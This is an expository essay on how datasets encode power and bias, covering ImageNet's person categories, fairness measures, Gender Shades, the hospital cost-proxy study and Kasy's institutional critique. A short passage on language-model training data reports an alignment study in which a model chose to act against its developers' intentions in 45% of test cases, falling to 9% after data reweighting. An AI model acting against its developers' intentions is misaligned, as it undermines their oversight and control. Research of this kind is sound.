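The best-known example supporting the power view is ImageNet, a dataset that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented in 2009. It grew to more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton researchers began in the 1980s, and the images came from search engines. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, sorted the images at an average of 50 a minute.

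Researchers competed each year to label a subset of the images. In 2012 a team from Toronto won by a wide margin with a neural network, which led much of the field to turn to that technique. By 2017, the best accuracy had risen from 71.8% to 97.3%. *Bringing the People Back In* compares a dataset with this status to the fruit fly in genetics, which laboratories use because it is available and easy to handle. Scientists can then forget how much their results depend on the fly.

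In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) examined ImageNet's "person" category, which the competition had hardly used, and found 2,833 subcategories. Many were harmless, such as "grandfather" and "cheerleader". Others were racist or sexual slurs, or judgments that no photograph could support. A child in sunglasses was labeled a "failure, loser", a young woman on a beach towel a "kleptomaniac", and a woman asleep in an airplane seat a "snob". ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, though a photograph can't show a person's academic rank. The people in the pictures hadn't agreed to any of this, and many of the images were their own holiday photographs.

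Crawford and the artist Paglen argued that deleting the worst labels wouldn't solve the problem. They held that any scheme for labeling people by their looks is political, because someone has to decide what an image means. To make their point publicly, they released ImageNet Roulette, a website that labeled visitors' photos using a model trained only on ImageNet's person categories.

In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) asked how such labels could have seemed acceptable. They analyzed the major texts about ImageNet's creation and impact and found three recurring themes: that more data are better, that computation can establish what images mean, and that some of the labor behind a dataset can stay hidden. These attitudes help explain how a child was labeled a "loser" without anyone intending an insult. The word was in WordNet, a search engine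 returned the child's picture for it, and a worker had about a second to approve the match.

The essay proves less about ImageNet's effects. The competition used 1,000 categories, and only three were kinds of people: scuba divers, baseball players and bridegrooms. Most of the famous models therefore never learned to label anyone a kleptomaniac. ImageNet Roulette did because its makers had trained it to, so it showed what the labels could do but not what effects they had already had. Some later models were trained on the full collection, and Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* argues that prejudice in the labels can carry over even after engineers replace the categories for a new task.

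#### The removal of the person categories

About 1.2 million images of people disappeared from ImageNet's website in January 2019, eight months before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused their removal, although Crawford and Paglen had been studying such datasets for two years. ImageNet's creators told Wired (2019) that their early quality control had been ineffective and described the cleanup as part of an ongoing effort to make machine learning fairer.

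They announced the details in September 2019, in the same week as the essay, and published them the next year as *Towards Fairer Datasets*. Twelve graduate students went through 2,832 person categories and marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining category brings an image to mind, on a scale from one to five. Of these, 1,081 scored below four, which left 158, fewer than 6% of the original categories.

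Both sides can claim this result. The second test measured a fault that Crawford and Paglen had complained about, that nobody can see from a photograph whether someone is a debtor or a snob, so measurement could address more of their criticism than they had allowed. But twelve students at one university decided which words were offensive, and the people in the pictures had no part in the decision. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) object to the categories that remain. They use the term "automated essentialism" for sorting human identity into fixed categories by looks alone, and a shorter list of less offensive categories still does that.

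#### A complaint against the critics

In their essay, Crawford and Paglen used a second dataset, JAFFE, as their example of how a training set is built. It contains photographs of ten Japanese women, each making seven facial expressions. According to the essay, JAFFE was meant to teach machines to recognize emotions, and it assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true emotional state.

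Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with two colleagues in the 1990s, replied that this was false. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he explains that the team photographed posed expressions for its own research, part of which compared a mathematical model of vision with people's judgments of how similar two faces look. Japanese viewers had rated how strongly each picture expressed each of six emotions, so the ratings record what viewers saw, not what the women felt. In his earlier essay, *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons questions the whole attempt to impose a "grandiose narrative" on such material.

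Lyons also objected to *Training Humans*, an exhibition in Milan in which Crawford and Paglen displayed more than a hundred of the JAFFE photographs. The women had posed for research, but the exhibition used their pictures to show how people's images are used in AI without their permission. Lyons accused the curators of breaching the ethical standards they themselves promoted.

He was defending his own work, and nothing in his reply justifies ImageNet's person categories. But his criticism is damaging because it applies the power view's own test of who decides what images mean. Crawford and Paglen decided what the images meant and presented that meaning to a far larger audience than JAFFE's documentation had. A critic who looks for hidden assumptions in a dataset should check that interpretation with the people who made the dataset and, where possible, with the people in it.

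### Why a representative dataset can still serve surveillance

After researchers showed that commercial face analysis worked worst on darker-skinned women, the obvious remedy was to collect more varied faces. IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of almost a million photographs from Flickr, and calculated how evenly the faces were spread across age, gender, skin tone and skull measurements. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but few of the people shown can have expected their faces to be used to train face recognition. Crawford and Paglen thought the even spread mainly made surveillance more efficient.

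In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Kyla Chasalow and Karen Levy make the general point that a dataset is representative if it can stand for some larger group, regardless of how its owner obtained the records and whether the people in it can control their use or will benefit. A good sample also gives its owner power over people who aren't in it, because the owner can draw conclusions about anyone who resembles the people who are. For example, if police use face recognition to identify people at protests and the system often misidentifies Black protesters, some of them may be wrongly arrested. Making the system work equally well on everybody would let the police identify all the protesters.

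Collecting the faces that a dataset lacks can also do harm. In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google's Pixel phone had sought out homeless Black people in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards. The scans were meant to make the phone work better for people with dark skin, but the people scanned were poorly placed to refuse and unlikely to buy the phone.

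Chasalow and Levy's best example dates from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the same premium as white ones but paid out only two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers defended this with the 1870 census and other figures, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans. From 1884, campaigners won laws against the practice in several Northern states. The campaigners questioned the data, arguing that death rates recorded so soon after slavery needn't hold in future. They also argued that equal treatment was a matter of right, which would have applied even if every figure had been correct and stayed correct.

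### Three wider theories

In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein apply feminist thought to data science. They ask who does the work, who benefits from it and whose goals it serves, and they want researchers to challenge these arrangements as well as record them. One of their examples is María Salguero, who began mapping killings of women in Mexico from press reports because official records were inadequate. Her map shows that people outside an institution can produce data that challenge it, though hers took years of distressing and mostly unpaid work. D'Ignazio and Klein think technical fixes for bias are worth making but leave a larger problem unsolved.

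Pratyusha Kalluri, a computer scientist, argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop asking whether an AI system is good or fair and ask how it shifts power. She reasoned that almost any company can call its product fair, whereas people can name who gains and who loses from a shift of power. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Kalluri and colleagues tried to trace such a shift by following computer vision papers to the patents that cited them. They found five times as many papers linked to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Computer vision grew enormously over those decades, so the increase alone doesn't show that the field turned toward surveillance, and a patented technology may never be used.

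In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare the collection of data with the seizure of land. They argue that colonial powers treated territory and labor as free for the taking, and that companies now treat daily life the same way. They liken the terms of service that users accept unread to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it, before taking their land. Critics answer that the comparison makes light of massacre and slavery, and that users get maps and messages in return for their data. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing how the two function as ways of taking a resource, not how violent they are. The theory draws attention to ownership, but it is less useful for explaining why one dataset sorts people into seven ethnicities and another into five.

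### What the power view predicts

A critic can object that no evidence could count against the power view, because its supporters can read annotators' arguments with a client as a sign of power and their agreement as a sign of power so complete that the annotators don't notice it. The objection is fair against the claim that all data are always biased, and against reading every case of agreement as submission. But the power view also has implications that could turn out to be false.

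If power decides labels, the client's label should be used even when the annotators know better. A researcher could test this by logging disagreements at a labeling company and asking independent experts to judge them without knowing who chose which label. If the annotators' label was used whenever the experts agreed with it, that would be strong evidence against the view. The fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia showed that clients had the last word, but it didn't include such a test, so nobody knows how often the clients were wrong.

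If the problem is power, we would also expect owners to repair the faults that embarrass them and keep the categories that make money. ImageNet fits this pattern, since its creators gave up categories that few researchers used. IBM fits less well, because it gave up a product and not just a category. In 2020 it told the US Congress that it had stopped offering general-purpose face recognition software and opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance. The announcement came during nationwide protests against police violence, so the company may have been protecting its reputation.

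The power view also predicts that institutions, like the invented welfare office, will count other people's failings more carefully than their own. Britain's real welfare department fits this prediction less well, because its yearly estimates of fraud and error include the benefits it underpaid. A defender of the power view would have to show a difference elsewhere, for instance in how much money and staff the department puts into finding other people's failings compared with its own.

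The hardest test is to separate the power of those who choose the categories from the power of those who own the system. The client in Sofia could have kept its product and budget but let the annotators, or the people in the photographs, rewrite the list of ethnicities. If the phone software would then have treated people differently, the choice of categories mattered in its own right. If not, the power lay with the client, and arguing over the list would have changed little.

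## The view that datasets can be measured and repaired

Annotators in Sofia used a list of seven ethnicities. No matter who wrote the list, a tester could count how often the finished phone software fails for each group, and the client could use the count to improve the software. Supporters of the measurement view start from this point. They can accept that clients and governments have power over datasets, but they think a number anyone can check is often the quickest way to make a powerful organization change something.

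The invented welfare office shows that this can take little work. Its random checks found the same 10% fraud rate in both districts. With 750 checks in A and 250 in B, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is about four percentage points. The analyst can therefore rule out fraud rates of, say, 15% in A and 5% in B, though not prove that the two rates are identical. This is enough to show that the office's three-to-one scores are wrong, without settling who should run the office.

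### Five families of measures

Nobody can read a training set of billions of words, so its builders often know little about its contents. In *Measuring Data*, Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring datasets to compare them, as people compare physical objects by properties like length and density. They sorted the measures researchers already use into five families.

| Family | What it measures | Example |
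|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two items or collections are | One added letter turns "Ann Lee" into "Anne Lee", so the distance is 1 and the two records may describe the same person |
| Density | How tightly items cluster | If software places similar photographs close together, 900 nearly identical beagles crowd into one spot and five huskies lie scattered |
| Diversity | How varied a collection is | If 90% of documents are in English and 10% in Spanish, two documents picked at random differ in language 18% of the time |
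| Tendency | What is typical, and how widely items spread around it | If the median "sentence" in a batch of web pages has 200 words, the batch probably contains menus or computer code |
| Association | How strongly two things go together | Captions that mention a woman mention a smile more often than chance predicts |

The diversity figure is the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares: 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. An even split between the two languages would give 0.5.

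Developers can take these measurements while they are still collecting data. If sentences suddenly get longer from one batch to the next, they can look for the cause before training a model on the text. Developers can also measure what a finished model writes, since its output is data too.

### An association worked through

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures association by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Take 10,000 captions, of which 2,000 contain "woman", 500 contain "smile" and 200 contain both. If the words were unrelated, we would expect 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of the captions, or 100, to contain both. The real number is twice that, so

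PMI = log₂(0.02 / (0.2 × 0.05)) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Each bit means a doubling of the pair's frequency relative to chance. Rare pairs can reach higher values than common ones, so analysts often divide by the largest value possible for a pair this frequent, which is −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.64. The normalized PMI is then 1 / 5.64, or about 0.18, on a scale where −1 means the words never occur together, 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. Mitchell and colleagues use this pair as an example of a stereotype that the measure can detect in a dataset.

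The count can also be used to plan a repair. "Smile" appears in 10% of the captions with "woman" but in only 3.75% of the others (300 of 8,000). If the analyst gives each of the 200 captions with both words a weight of 0.35 during training, the rate in the "woman" group falls to about 3.75% and the PMI to about zero. Giving the other 300 captions with "smile" a weight of about 2.85 each would also bring the PMI to about zero, by raising the rate in the other group to 10%. The PMI therefore can't be used to decide which repair is better.

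### Cost as a proxy for illness

American health systems run programs that give their sickest patients extra nurses and appointments. Many find these patients with commercial software that scores everyone's future needs. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used tool's scores and the health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital.

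The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The model had no data on race. It was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in that year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor even when they are insured. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

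An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have passed the model. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

In the study's best-known result, a simulated correction of the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new models on the hospital's data and found a smaller change. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in a model that predicted total costs and 26.7% in one that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The second model would be less useful to anyone who wants to save money, because its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

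Doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from among those with the same scores.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams kept the same model and features but replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the product, so this reduction was measured on stored records, not in patient care.

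Supporters of the power view would expect owners to keep the categories that make them money. This manufacturer had sold its product on predictions of cost, but it worked with its critics to change the label. The new label still included cost, though, so the manufacturer didn't have to give up the aim of saving money.

### Gender Shades and the companies' response

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They first examined the photographs researchers were using for such tests. In one US government collection, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a product could have misjudged all of them and still scored above 95% accuracy.

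They therefore made a test set of their own, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six skin types that doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. On the whole set, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time, which a company could have presented as good enough to sell. The errors by skin type and sex looked very different:

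| Product | All faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The gap might have been due to better photographs from the European parliaments. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which showed people of many skin tones in consistent lighting and poses. Every mistake Microsoft's product made on these portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

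The last column comes from a second audit in August 2018, by which time all three companies had released new versions. The companies had never received the test photographs, so they can't have trained on them. The second audit also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's product was wrong 31.4% of the time and Kairos's 22.5%. Public criticism probably sped up the repairs, though without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos we can't tell how fast they were improving on their own. IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, because it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

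The repair covered one task. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

Testing has since become more careful about the people in the pictures. For a test set published in *Nature* in 2025, Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who were paid, gave consent and can withdraw it. IBM had taken its photographs from Flickr. Xiang's team traced some models' lower accuracy for people who use "she" partly to the greater variety of their hairstyles, which gives engineers a more specific problem to fix than a gap between genders. Requiring consent made the collection far smaller than IBM's, and it is meant mainly for testing,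 so developers still need another source of training pictures.

### Counting what governments leave out

Standard measures have sometimes protected the weaker party. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1789, at the start of the French Revolution, people asked in their lists of grievances for uniform measures so that they would get fair pay, and the metric system followed.

Activists in Latin America have used their own counts of killings to challenge governments. Feminicide is the killing of women for reasons related to their gender, and many activists use the word to include the state's role in allowing it. Official records often file these deaths as ordinary homicides. Julia Monárrez Fragoso, a scholar and activist, documented 442 killings of women and girls in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, between 1993 and 2005. National statistics left out the motive, any earlier violence and the victim's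 relationship to the killer. For *Feminicide and counterdata production*, D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten groups doing similar work in six countries, and their wider project has cataloged more than 150 such efforts. They call information that institutions neglect to collect "missing data" and the activists' own records "counterdata".

These gaps also exist outside Mexico. *Understudied and underaddressed*, a 2024 review of research on femicide, cites United Nations findings that records of four in ten killings of women lack the details needed to classify them. *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women* (2026) notes that police records in Italy miss most violence against women because few victims report it. By contrast, each entry in María Salguero's map of Mexico can include the relationship between victim and killer and the type of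 feminicide, according to *Data Justice Stories* (2022).

D'Ignazio told MIT News' *3 Questions* in 2024 that activists' counts of feminicides differed greatly from official ones and that journalists now consult the activists as authorities. The activists work from news reports and don't treat their totals as complete, because they know the press overlooks some deaths. D'Ignazio's team offered to build software that would find cases, verify them and enter them in the database automatically. The activists refused full automation because they regard reading about each woman as a way of bearing witness. A person also has to make the final decision on each case, because laws and activist groups define feminicide differently.

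Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, addressed the problem of definitions in workshops where journalists and activists labeled news stories about such violence together. Participants worked toward "tactical consensus", which lets people use common labels for a task without pretending that their differences are gone. They had much more say than the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia. This process also takes far more time per label, and the researchers acknowledge that the material is a burden on the people who read it.

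It is harder to establish whether the counts have saved lives. D'Ignazio and colleagues write that the "Ni Una Menos" marches, which began in Argentina in 2015, and protests over the killings in Ciudad Juárez helped bring about new laws. The counts and the marches belonged to the same movement, so it is difficult to say how much the counts contributed.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

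A manager who rejects a woman for a job may lie about the reason or not know it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that courts could detect discrimination more easily if a model made the decision. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its code, but a court's expert can run it, change "woman" to "man" in the application and run it again to see whether the decision changes.

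They distinguish the "screener", a program that scores applicants, from the "trainer", a program that uses past data to build the screener. If the screener favors men, an investigator can check which outcome the trainer was set to predict, which features it had and whose records it used. If none of these explains the gap, the cause may lie outside the hiring process, for instance in unequal schools. The hospital study used much the same approach. The researchers knew which label the model was trained to predict and could identify it as the source of the disparity. No interview with a doctor would have shown the source so clearly.

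Kleinberg and colleagues also defend letting some models use race as an input, a repair that many people would find surprising. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able white ones. A model without data on race has to treat the letters as equally accurate for both groups, but a model with that data can detect that Black students earn better college grades than their letters suggest and correct for the difference. A court might not allow this, because anti-discrimination law is often meant to prevent decision-makers from considering race at all.

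The paper overstates the contrast between people and software when it says that experiments of this kind are impossible with people. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the paper and also worked on the hospital study, had already run such an experiment with Marianne Bertrand. They sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names got 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. They couldn't send the same résumé to the same recruiter twice under different names and expect a fair comparison, but this is easy to do with software.

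The argument depends on organizations keeping records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make them store training data and every other component of a model, and warn that without such rules discrimination could become even harder to detect. If the invented welfare office kept only its model, an investigator would see that district A scores higher but might never learn why. With the office's table, the investigator could find the 9,000 unchecked households labeled "no fraud".

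### Repairs to the training data of language models

The hospital trial changed a single column, but developers of language models have to repair text that nobody has read in full. Since 2025, researchers have tested such repairs by training otherwise similar models on different data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated ones. Further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the removed kind of material restored little of the lost knowledge. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*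 (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. This removed as much of the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the models' other abilities, and filtering worked better as the models got larger.

Reweighting a dataset can change a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model on extra documents in which AI systems act as their developers intend. The share of test cases in which the model chose to act against those intentions fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

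Removing bad text isn't always the best repair. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the training data of small models. The models at first produced more toxic text, but they also learned to represent toxicity more distinctly, so the researchers could suppress it afterwards with less damage to the models' other abilities. A developer who judged the datasets only by their toxicity would have chosen the cleaner one and ended up with a worse model.

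All of these are laboratory results on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A repair that works on stored data can also fail in use, as Amsterdam found when it reweighted the training data for a welfare fraud model.

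## The view that power lies in goals, institutions and ownership

Women who drove for Uber in the United States earned about 7% less per hour than men, according to a 2018 study that current and former Uber employees helped to write. The software that assigned trips did not take gender into account. The study traced the whole gap to where people drove, how fast they drove and how much experience they had, so an engineer would have found no fault in the data to fix. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, accepts these numbers but asks why women left the platform much more often than men. If harassment by passengers was one reason, which the study didn't examine, Uber could make harassment easier to report and punish it more firmly without changing the data.

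Supporters of the institutional view think that an organization's goals, rules and property usually determine how it treats people, and that data mainly help it do what it already wanted to do. Better data can then leave people worse off, because the organization gets better at pursuing its own goal.

### A fairness test that a perfect predictor passes

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe worked this idea out mathematically. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, begin with a decision-maker, such as an employer, who selects people to serve a goal. Write W = 1 for a person the employer hires and W = 0 for anyone else. M is the person's "merit", which here means only what the person contributes to the employer's goal, and c is the cost of hiring. The employer wants to maximize

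average of W × (M − c).

Nobody can see M in advance, so the employer predicts it from recorded features x. If m(x) is the average merit of people with those features, the best rule is to hire when

m(x) > c.

Common fairness tests ask whether the employer treats people of equal merit alike, whatever their group. The test that Kasy and Abebe concentrate on, predictive parity, requires the people hired from each group to have the same average merit:

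average M of those hired from group 1 = average M of those hired from group 2.

For example, an employer might have 100 Green and 100 Blue applicants, of whom 60 Greens and 80 Blues would be productive. A productive worker brings in 1 unit of money, an unproductive one brings in nothing, and the wage is 0.5. At first the employer knows only each applicant's group. It hires everybody, because the average Green would bring in 0.6 and the average Blue 0.8, both more than the wage. Then it buys software that predicts perfectly who would be productive.

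| | Knows only the group | Predicts perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Greens hired | 100 | 60 |
| Blues hired | 100 | 80 |
| Average merit of Greens hired | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average merit of Blues hired | 0.8 | 1 |
| Predictive parity | Fails | Passes |
| Employer's profit | 40 | 70 |
| Applicants without a job | 0 | 60 |

The employer passes the test only after it has turned away 60 people, 40 of them Green. Its extra profit of 30 equals the wages it no longer pays them. Kasy and Abebe conclude that under such tests, the decision-maker's goal is the standard of fairness. An employer with perfect foresight who cares only about profit is therefore fair by definition, no matter why fewer Greens are productive.

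The example doesn't cover what the 60 people do next. If they find work that suits them better, everyone may gain. But one case in which inequality grows while the test result improves is enough for the argument, and the example provides one.

The paper's second case concerns what happens outside the decision. Half of each group is qualified, and people in the better-off group already have one unit of income from elsewhere. A job adds one more unit. While the government subsidizes hiring from the worse-off group, the employer hires all of that group and the qualified half of the other, so three-quarters of people end up with one unit and a quarter with two. This hiring fails predictive parity. When the subsidy ends, the employer hires only qualified people, which satisfies predictive parity but leaves a quarter of people with no income.

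Kasy and Abebe also applied the argument to records from COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They compared the real scores with two imagined alternatives. In one, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In the other, the scores predicted reoffending perfectly.

| | Adjusted by race | Real scores | Perfect prediction |
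|---|---|---|---|
| Black–white difference in reoffending among those rated risky | 12 points | 4 points | 0 |
| Black–white difference in average jail time | 12.2 days | 23.5 days | 23.0 days |
| Spread of jail time (middle half of defendants) | 23.8 days | 25.0 days | 59.9 days |

Predictive parity improves from left to right. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles at the first step and then stays about the same. The spread of jail time among all defendants more than doubles at the second step. The estimates assume that nothing unrecorded affected both a defendant's score and time in jail, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. Many people would want those who go on to commit crimes to spend longer in jail than those who don't, so they wouldn't count all of the wider spread as an injustice.

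### Whose welfare a system changes

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) imagines a company that promotes whoever its software predicts will add most to profits. The software passes over Lakisha because it predicts that she will have children, and Jamal because it predicts that he will care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that this isn't discrimination, since the software is maximizing profits as intended. Kasy thinks the economist should have asked instead how the software affects the lives of the people it evaluates.

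To answer that, an auditor first has to choose an outcome that matters to those people, such as income or days in jail, and decide how much weight each person's gain should get. The effect of replacing one system with another is then roughly

average of (change in a person's chance of selection) × (what selection does for the person) × (the person's weight).

In the hiring example, perfect prediction moved 30 units from workers to the employer. If everyone's money is weighted equally, total welfare doesn't change. If poorer people's money is weighted more heavily, welfare falls when the workers are poorer than the employer's owners. An auditor has to state the weights to use the formula, but can't use it to determine which weights are right.

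Kasy and Abebe also work backward from decisions to the weights that would justify them. Suppose a place in a training program costs 10 and would be worth 20 to Ana but 5 to Ben. If the office gives Ben a place and refuses Ana, that choice is justified only if Ben's weight is above 10/5 = 2 and Ana's is below 10/20 = 0.5. The office is acting as if a gain for Ben mattered more than four times as much as the same gain for Ana. Kasy and Abebe propose such weights as one measure of social power.

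The weights are better at showing whom a rule favors than who has power. A hospital that treats children first gives them high weights, but the children have no control over the hospital. To find out who has power, we still have to ask who set the rule.

### The means of prediction

Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* (2025) is about that question. The title adapts Marx's "means of production" and refers to the data, computers, expertise and energy needed to build AI. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research center on inequality, Kasy described nearly all AI as the pursuit of some number, such as clicks on advertisements, and said that the main question is who gets to pick that number.

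In a review of the book, the economist Autor (2026) uses Facebook to show how this view differs from the measurement view. If Facebook's software spreads falsehoods while maximizing engagement and profit, an engineer may call the objective badly specified. Kasy replies that the software did what its owner designed it to do, and that the conflict is between the owner and the public. Kasy also argues that the choice of algorithm matters little, since different algorithms give roughly the same predictions for the same problem. Citizens can therefore debate the objective without understanding neural networks, much as people who can't build a car can vote on who has right of way at a crossing.

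Kasy wants laws that make organizations disclose what their systems maximize. Randomly chosen citizens' councils could then debate the objective and perhaps change it. Ireland used a similar council before liberalizing its abortion laws, though its members only made recommendations. Autor notes that Kasy doesn't fully address whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to any concentrated corporate power.

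### Why individual consent settles little

Kasy argues that withholding one's own data does almost nothing to help a person escape such a system, because a model learns patterns from many people and can apply them to someone who contributed nothing. In the invented welfare office, a household in district A gets its score from its neighbors' records.

In "A Relational Theory of Data Governance" (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen distinguishes vertical from horizontal data relations. Privacy law mostly deals with the vertical relation, between a person and the company that collects the person's data. Data also create horizontal relations among people who resemble each other. In one of Viljoen's examples, a company collects pictures of its users' tattoos, and officials use them to pick out suspected gang members. Someone with a similar tattoo may be detained without ever having used the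 service. Neither getting the users' consent nor paying them for their pictures would make that fair.

Viljoen imagines two organizations that collect the same records of household water use, one to profit from what they reveal about customers and the other to manage water during a drought. The records could be identical, so the difference lies in the purpose and in who has a say over it. Viljoen therefore doesn't conclude that collecting data is wrong. The example strongly supports the institutional view, and it is also an argument for collective control, since no household can decide alone how a city shares its water.

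### Algorithmic bureaucracies

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the fairness textbook, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that a model can't be fair or unfair on its own. He wants researchers to study whole "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the people who set goals, the rules or models that turn goals into policy, and the staff who apply them to cases.

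The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials compare a few policies and find out what they value by choosing among them. They seldom state their goals first and then look for the policy that best serves them, though many technologists assume they do. Machine learning doesn't allow for this, because a programmer needs the objective before training starts. If the officials can't supply one, an unelected programmer may pick whatever is technically convenient.

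A score's effect also depends on the staff who use it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within any one county, release rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. An audit of the scoring tool alone could not have found this difference between judges.

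Narayanan thinks researchers should keep measuring, and he praises a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify it. The finding concerns how much risk justifies detention, a threshold that an office sets and that doesn't come from the training data.

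*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that Narayanan worked on, makes a stronger claim. It examines systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them. To show what can go wrong, it describes an invented state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Living in a wealthy neighborhood predicts safe driving, so families move to one to improve their children's scores. Parents can't plan when to buy a car, and teenagers who fail get no explanation they could use in an appeal. The developers also used speeding violations as a stand-in for accidents, so the safety gains are smaller than promised.

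The paper presents seven such objections and checks them against eight real systems, including COMPAS and a tool for screening families for child maltreatment. A draft from February 2023 rates the evidence as concrete for 22 of the 56 combinations and as partial or circumstantial for the other 34. For a life insurance score, all seven ratings are partial. Wang and colleagues blame some of the gaps in evidence on company secrecy and conclude that developers should have to justify their systems before using them. They suggest alternatives such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

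Their objections don't all support the institutional view. Using arrests to represent crime is a fault in the data, and so is training a model in one place and using it in another. Others would remain even if the records were perfect. For example, a college may correctly predict that a student will leave, but counseling won't help if the student is moving to another city.

### When algorithmic power is legitimate

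In *Lecture I*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that power exercised through algorithms can be justified and shouldn't simply be eliminated. If all power over others were wrong, the welfare office would have to close whether or not it used a model. Lazar sets three conditions: the power must serve a justified end, follow legitimate procedures and belong to someone with the authority to use it. For the welfare office, this means asking whether finding fraud is worth the intrusion, whether households can learn why they were chosen and appeal, and whether the law gives the right to decide to this office rather than to its software supplier.

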